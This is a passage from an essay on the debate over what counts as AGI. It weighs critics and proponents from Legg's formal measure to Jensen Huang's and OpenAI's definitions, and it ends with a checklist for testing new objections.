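Here π is the system and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The measure adds up these weighted rewards over every environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

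The formula supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues on breadth, since a system that did well only at exam questions would miss most of the sum. But it has no pass mark and makes no reference to humans, so it can't establish whether a system has reached AGI. The score also doesn't depend on how a system earns its rewards. This is awkward for the rest of their argument, which objects to treating behaviour as decisive without looking at the underlying mechanism. Gilestro, who takes the opposite side, cites the same 2007 work to support judging machines purely by what they do.

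Chen and colleagues start with a definition of AGI very close to the one Legg gave in 2023. Their standard changes later in the article, as Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on the philosophy site Daily Nous (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). When critics say that AGI needs a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias and mention a disembodied alien who communicates by radio. Story replies that they defined AGI by comparison with humans. The alien might well be intelligent yet unable to do some things people do. *Turing cycles* (2026) contains a similar complaint, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". They could answer that moving about isn't a cognitive task, but then they should have said so in the definition.

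A more serious gap is that the evidence doesn't cover "almost all" cognitive tasks. Conversation, olympiad problems and PhD-level questions don't test, for example, the formation of new long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero in 2025. Newer models may do better, but olympiad results can't show whether they do.

Marcus has been fairly consistent. He asked for reliability comparable to a human's in 2022, long before this dispute. But the demand to look at mechanisms is harder to find in his earlier standards. The definition of AGI that he co-wrote in 2025 scores a system on ten abilities, regardless of how it achieves them. He and his co-authors also complain about economic definitions of AGI, then offer economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

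Their charge of redefinition is therefore partly right. The term has changed, but they don't show that Chen and colleagues ever held a stricter standard and then dropped it. Its meaning has also become stricter in some uses and looser in others. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's article for Scientific American, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the leading chatbots of 2023 counted as "Emerging AGI" on the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed that year, though none had reached "Competent AGI". People could therefore have cited the scale in 2023 either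 to announce AGI or to deny it.

### Executives with lower standards

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI systems, has openly lowered the standard for AGI. In 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. R&D World reports that his working definition was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral for a while and then "kind of dies away". He conceded that the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia was zero.

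Huang was candid, but if his definition is a revision, it is a degenerating one, because knowing that agents meet it lets us predict almost nothing about what else they can do. He had to add separately that they couldn't build a lasting company. A lucky teenager could also meet the definition, and a fairly simple program might too if it released enough apps.

OpenAI committed itself to a much higher standard in its charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) compares this with a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to check than intelligence but has little to do with it, as Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2022 by selling oil.

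When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. The company's charter makes this claim easy to judge in principle. OpenAI would have to show that Astra does most economically valuable work better than people, with a high degree of autonomy. A high score on a set of puzzle games can't show that. If the company now thinks its charter set the wrong standard, it should say so and explain why, as it would expect its critics to do.

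AGI may be a poor milestone for the economy, partly because so many definitions are in use. The first nuclear explosion was a milestone because nobody could miss it and it had immediate consequences. AGI has no such moment, because capabilities improve gradually and unevenly, and businesses can take decades to reorganise around a new technology. On this view, employers and regulators can't act on a company's announcement that it has reached AGI, and arguments about whether somebody moved the goalposts are mostly a waste of time. But people have attached consequences to the word, and the panel that has to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI will still need a definition.

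### Standards nobody can meet

Some critics never have to move their standard because nothing could meet it. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap, in which people define real intelligence so that a certain kind of being can't have it, then dismiss whatever that being does as imitation.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, who was enslaved as a child in West Africa and published a book of accomplished poems in 1773. Printers in Boston had doubted that she wrote them, and eighteen prominent citizens signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed the poems as "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro thinks nothing she could have written would have changed Jefferson's mind. He insists that the moral situations are not comparable and that only the faulty reasoning is the same.

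He offers seven checks for spotting the trap. The most useful is to ask what evidence would change the critic's mind. Another is to ask whether the critic would apply the same standard to people, who also learn from what they read.

Critics often object that a model may have seen the answers in training. Testers can check this by writing new problems and keeping them private, so Gilestro goes too far when he calls the objection unfalsifiable by design. He himself describes researchers who gave an AI system 700 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It produced apparently new solutions to five, and the researchers looked through its reasoning for signs that it had copied them. The objection is unfalsifiable only if the critic would repeat it whatever the researchers found.

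He also treats it as a warning sign when a critic objects to how a system works instead of what it does. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment on Daily Nous, explains why asking how it works can be reasonable. Block's table would give all the right replies without any intelligence, so good output alone can't be enough to show intelligence. When a person says something clever, we also have the relevant evidence that a human brain produced it. In Maudlin's comparison, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that people have been making convincing fakes.

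Gilestro replies to Block that the table would have to be larger than the observable universe, so any real system that passes a demanding test must be doing something more interesting. Maudlin thinks this misses the point, because the table only has to show that something could behave intelligently without being intelligent. When another commenter asked him whether any performance could be good enough, he said no. He still leaves room for evidence about how the machine works, though his answer sounds like the trap. His position is weak because he wants the machine to work in ways "appropriately similar" to ours while admitting that we don't understand how we do it, so nobody could yet carry out that comparison in full.

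Researchers can answer narrower questions about mechanism, though. Gilestro describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They looked inside the model and found that it represented which pieces were where. A critic who had said that such models only learn which moves tend to follow others would have had to drop that claim, at least for this model. Gilestro points out that a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes and its training text 30 to 100 times more, so the model can't have memorised everything. It could still have memorised some famous exam questions.

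Both sides cite the same experiment. Loru and colleagues asked language models and people to judge the reliability of news sites. Gilestro reports that the models agreed with expert ratings on 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites, while the people did about as well as chance. He thinks it is absurd to call the models' success an illusion of judgment. Quattrociocchi, who worked on the study, and his co-authors stress that when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people became less confident but the models still gave firm verdicts.

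Another experiment could settle part of this. If the models rely on the style and vocabulary of a site, as the study suggests, they should misjudge a new site that publishes false stories in the sober tone of a good newspaper. If the models do as well as before, the objection is much weaker. The people should take the same test, since they may rely on style too.

The strongest claim of this kind is that AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a defence of an earlier book, argues that building AGI would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. This claim moves no goalposts, because no benchmark score would ever have counted against it. But a proof of impossibility should have observable consequences. Its defenders could name a task they think no machine will ever do, and each year that machines failed at it would be some evidence for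 the claim.

### What to do with a new objection

Someone who hears a new objection after an AI system has passed a test can go through these steps.

1. Get the concession first. If the system met the old standard on its stated terms, the critic should say so before discussing another one.
2. Ask how a system could have passed without the ability in question. If the critic can describe a way, as Sam could with the map, the test needs correcting, however late the objection comes.
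3. Ask what the system will get wrong if the objection is true. If the critic has no answer, set the objection aside until they do.
4. If the objection is about how the system works, ask what somebody could find inside it, or in its mistakes, that would settle the matter.
5. Give the new test to people as well. If most of them fail, it isn't a test of ordinary human ability.
6. Ask which result would end the argument, and write down the answer with the date.
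7. Do the same when somebody lowers a standard to announce a success. Ask what else a system that meets the lower standard should be able to do, and check whether it can.
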